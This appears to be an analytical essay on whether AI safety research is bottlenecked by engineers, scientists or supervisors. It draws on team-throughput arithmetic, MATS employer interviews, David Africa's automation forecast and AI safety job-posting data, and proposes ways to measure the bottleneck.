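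The formula also gives a minimum for the share of time researchers spent on coding. If faster coding alone doubles a researcher's output, the rest of the work took at most half of their time. So if Kwa is right that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, implementation took more than half of the time there before agents arrived, which supports what Jones said about his own employer. But Kwa's estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not only safety.

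Speeding up implementation alone could make a project ten times as fast only if implementation took up at least 90% of the work. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most research on making AI more capable will become ten times as fast before safety research does, partly because it relies more on engineering than on new insights. The forecaster spent only about a week on the question and warned that the conclusions were very uncertain. But the reasoning fits the arithmetic, since agents would have to speed up much more than the coding to make the invented project ten times as fast.

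Dividing the work between two people makes the constraint sharper. Suppose a scientist does the four weeks and an engineer does the six, and each starts on the next project without waiting for the last one to finish. The engineer then sets the pace, because the engineer's part takes longer.

| Team | Scientists can handle one project every | Engineers can handle one project every | Team finishes one every |
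|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scientist, 1 engineer | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2 scientists, 1 engineer | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1 scientist, 2 engineers | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1 scientist, 1 engineer 5 times as fast | 4 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 2 scientists, 1 engineer 5 times as fast | 2 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 2 weeks |

A second engineer would raise the original team's output by 50%, while a second scientist would add nothing. Once agents make the engineer five times as fast, a second scientist would double the output and a second engineer would add nothing. The same team could therefore truthfully report a shortage of engineers one year and a shortage of scientists a year or two later. Two teams could also report opposite shortages at the same time if one used agents heavily and the other didn't.

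Real teams are more flexible than this. After the speed-up the engineer is idle 70% of the time, so they could take over one of the scientist's four weeks of work, perhaps by analysing results. The scientist would then need three weeks per project and the engineer 2.2, so the team would finish a project every three weeks without hiring anyone. This works only if the engineer can do some of the scientist's job, which is an argument for hiring people with both skills.

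### What employers told MATS in 2024 and 2025

MATS Research runs a programme that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, so it needs to know whom employers want. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. It then sorted safety researchers into three types, while acknowledging that few people fit neatly into one:

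- Connectors link theory with experiments and develop new lines of research. MATS gave Paul Christiano as an example.
- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from each one and decide what to try next. Chris Olah was among its examples.
- Amplifiers know enough about the research to follow it, but contribute mainly by managing people and projects and by communicating.

Most employers wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies had a backlog of experiments to run and questions not yet turned into experiments. They also expected strong software skills in almost every job, since a weak programmer could get lost in their large codebases. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators, because their founders could no longer manage everyone. Few employers wanted more Connectors.

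This partly supports Jones. Teams had experiments they lacked the people to run, and good programmers were in demand. But an Iterator also has to judge what to try next, so employers mostly wanted people who could do some of a scientist's work as well as an engineer's. Among organisations with fewer than ten staff, MATS ranked Iterators above machine learning engineers.

The number of people an employer wants in each role is also a poor guide to which role is the bottleneck. Many interviewees wanted something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. But if each Amplifier can manage five Iterators, and the existing managers are already busy, the organisation can't use any of the 50 until it has hired at least one Amplifier.

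The low demand for Connectors may reflect which organisations MATS interviewed more than what the field needs. Most small safety organisations form around one founder's idea and don't need a second person with a different one. A reader of the study commented that asking these organisations how many Connectors they needed was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. Someone with a new research direction might be more useful starting another organisation, and MATS could not interview organisations that did not exist yet.

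MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews that also covered some policy organisations. John Teichman, who did the interviews, called the result a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". This time, the main problem for technical organisations was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Organisations with money to hire chose only people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted because they could not risk mistakes.

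A shortage of supervisors could keep a team from hiring good engineers even when it has the money. Suppose a nonprofit has two senior researchers, who can each supervise four people, and enough money for 12 junior staff. It can employ only eight, however many good engineers apply. Hiring a third senior researcher would let it fill the other four places, adding five people in total.

MATS found that the largest companies, by contrast, treated safety research and putting its results into released models as separate jobs. The second job required the skills of a senior software engineer and often went to someone who already knew the company's systems. Shah described a similar need at Google DeepMind, where he wanted more people who could get an obvious change into Gemini. Outside training programmes can do little about this shortage, and public adverts may not show it, because the companies often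 fill these jobs internally. Some large organisations couldn't hire even when good candidates were available, because of internal limits on staff numbers.

Interviewees also thought AI tools helped senior engineers more than junior ones. Experienced engineers noticed an agent's bad designs, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. In late 2025 employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. These forecasts are hard to weigh because MATS hadn't formally checked how its 2024 findings had held up.

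### Africa's case against paying for implementation

David Africa, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, went further in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). He argued that technical execution was no longer the main limit on alignment research, because AI was rapidly automating it. He said the limit was now judging which directions matter and what he called formalization, turning a vague worry into a precise question that someone can study. He concluded that the field should stop funding implementation capacity and invest heavily in researchers with good taste.

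Africa expected AI to automate a task sooner if people could specify it clearly, check the output easily and get quick feedback, if there was plenty of training data for that kind of work, and if the task didn't combine many subjects. He used these properties to sort research into four categories.

| Category | Example | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a known test on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
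| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | Progress, with no sign that AI was about to stall |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, but no great change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

The hypothetical project on false claims about testing code includes all four. An agent could easily queue the 60 training runs. Deciding whether "this passes the tests" counts as a claim to have run them is formalization, and the result depends on that decision. Someone also had to decide that false claims were worth studying.

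Africa's evidence is strongest for agents carrying out specified tasks, and agent tests published later in 2026 mostly support his view. He also projected how long a task agents could complete, starting from METR's time horizon of about 14.5 hours, which he noted might be too high. If the horizon doubled every 129 days, agents could complete tasks of four to five days by April 2027. He thought this would be enough for them to take over open-ended experimental work but not a whole research project. METR has since said that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this part of the forecast is hard to check.

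Africa had much less evidence about formalization. He called the quantitative evidence "Thin!" and asked readers for good benchmarks. His main support was that three of his team's five research agendas included an explicit statement that the right precise questions hadn't been found. That is useful information about his team, but five agendas is a small sample, and several of his examples involve mathematical theory, where questions are especially hard to pin down. The agent that measured a model's personality by counting words from a list is a good example of poor formalization, but Africa was one of the people who judged that paper, so it isn't independent support for his view.

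His advice to stop funding implementation is also less drastic than it sounds. Taken literally, it means not paying people mainly to carry out specifications that an agent could follow, which some of the best engineers would probably be glad to stop doing. He wanted to hire people who could build tools that make the most of agents, and he thought research infrastructure should be built straight away, and much of that work is engineering.

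### Where the accounts disagree

Part of the apparent conflict between Africa and Shah comes from their different uses of "implementation". Africa mostly means carrying out a clear specification, such as training a sparse autoencoder with settings someone else chose. Shah means getting a safety change into Gemini while still meeting perhaps 100 other requirements. That work is hard to specify, slow to check and involves many teams, so by Africa's own criteria it should be among the harder kinds of engineering to automate. Shah could therefore be right that his team needs more implementers even if Africa is right that a funder shouldn't pay a small lab to hire them.

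They also work on different problems. Shah said his team had plenty of ideas, while Africa's team was still looking for precise questions. A company with a product can list what it wants to fix, but a team studying whether one AI system can safely train its successor may not yet know how to define success. An extra engineer would speed up the first kind of work but might only help the second team answer the wrong question sooner.

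Africa and MATS seem to agree that senior people are scarce, but MATS found a lack of people to supervise juniors, while Africa wanted people to choose and sharpen questions. These needs compete for the same hours. A senior researcher who works 40 hours a week and spends four on each person she supervises has 32 hours left for her own thinking if she has two juniors, but only eight hours if she has eight. If MATS is right, a funder should pay for more supervision, perhaps by employing research managers who needn't be outstanding researchers themselves. If Africa is right, the funder should protect her time for thinking and give her agents instead of juniors.

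MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years of late 2025, or between about the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, while Africa expected near-full automation of specified work between September 2026 and March 2027. A researcher who starts a two-year contract in late 2026 to run experiments could do very well if the interviewees are right and badly if Africa is. Some of the evidence Africa reported counts against his own forecast. He wrote that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, saw a key shortage of people who are smart at carrying out work, although Greenblatt also named a lack of taste about what to pursue as the primary limit on alignment research.

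The answer may also differ between employers that use the same agents. An engineer at a large company can run hundreds of experiments at once, whereas a nonprofit with eight GPUs may keep them busy all week. If each experiment has to wait two days for a GPU, faster coding won't help the nonprofit, because a shortage of GPUs, rather than of engineers or scientists, would limit its research.

### Full inboxes and empty desks

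Hiring data mostly show whom employers advertise for, so they may not settle whether the 2021 claim still holds. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counts the skills attached to AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026.

| Employer | Postings | Software engineering | Research | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,654 | 20.7% | 43% | 9.9% |
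| AI companies | 645 | 39.2% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 33% | 54.4% | 20.9% |

AI companies asked for information security skills in 48.7% of their postings, more often than for software engineering or research. They asked for software engineering slightly more often than research. Across all employers, almost half of the software jobs also required research skills. But "research" can include policy research, and the job board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks are likely to do good. A job filled in a week counts the same as one that stays empty for a year, so the figures can't show which skills are scarce.

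More direct evidence comes from a 2025 survey in which 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations working on making advanced AI go well which people were hard to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the hardest to find were potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Engineers weren't on the list, which suggests that by 2025 they weren't the scarcest people across the field as a whole. This doesn't refute Jones, because the survey included policy organisations, which have little use for engineers, and an average over all 38 could hide a serious shortage at a few technical labs.

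Employers may also have trouble filling jobs even when they have plenty of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates a round who seemed ready to advance immediately. Yet positions stayed empty for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a job unfilled than hire the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

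Selecting candidates takes up scarce time. Spending five minutes on each of 670 applications takes about 56 hours, and the person best able to judge them may be the same senior researcher who has no time to supervise anyone. Employers have reason to be careful, since one organisation found that some candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trials. But a vacancy that stays open because nobody has time to choose doesn't show a lack of suitable applicants. Most of these jobs were in operations, policy and similar areas, so the interviews are better evidence of how the employers hire than of how many good engineers there are.

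The supply of junior researchers, at least, seems large. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a literature review, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had a senior title. The eight organisations are a small part of the field, and the count leaves out the largest AI companies and unadvertised jobs. Even so, the count fits what MATS heard about supervision.

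Several of these accounts aren't independent. Zurek warned that her review relied heavily on material from MATS and its staff, so its agreement with MATS isn't separate confirmation. MATS also has an interest in the subject, because it trains researchers and raises money to train more. Still, MATS's finding that organisations couldn't absorb the juniors already available is more believable because it was inconvenient for a training programme. Jones's claim that the field needed engineers is harder to judge in this way, since he was an engineer hiring engineers himself.

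### Data that would settle it

The easiest useful record to keep would be a log of waiting time. Whenever work was held up, the team would write down how long it waited and for whom or what. If a project lost 20 days waiting for code, five for a supervisor's comments and two for GPUs, engineering would be the obvious place to add people. Safety organisations could start next week, and a few large ones could publish the totals without revealing their research.

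However, the log would not show the problem that worries Africa, because nobody waits for a question that no one has thought of. A team that lacked good questions might have no delays and publish a steady stream of papers that changed nobody's mind. To detect this, outside reviewers could read finished papers a year later and judge separately whether the question was worth asking and whether the team had answered it well. If most papers gave good answers to questions that weren't worth asking, more engineering would be a poor investment.

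Employers could also publish how long each vacancy stayed open, how many applicants passed the technical test and how many turned the job down. If 30 people passed and the job still stayed empty for six months, the cause was slow decision-making rather than a shortage of engineers. Salary data would also help, because an employer that badly needs one kind of worker normally offers more, but it is an imperfect guide because safety engineers' salaries also depend on what the rest of the AI industry pays.

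An experiment would be more convincing. A funder could find 20 similar small labs and randomly give ten an experienced engineer for a year and the other ten a research manager on the same budget. If a typical lab finishes three projects a year, with the usual random variation for numbers that small, the two groups' averages could easily differ by up to about 1.5 projects by chance, so the experiment would detect only a very large advantage unless the funder repeated it over several years or found more labs. Counting projects would also favour the engineers if the managers helped mainly by stopping bad projects early, so reviewers would have to judge quality too, without knowing which kind of help each lab had received.
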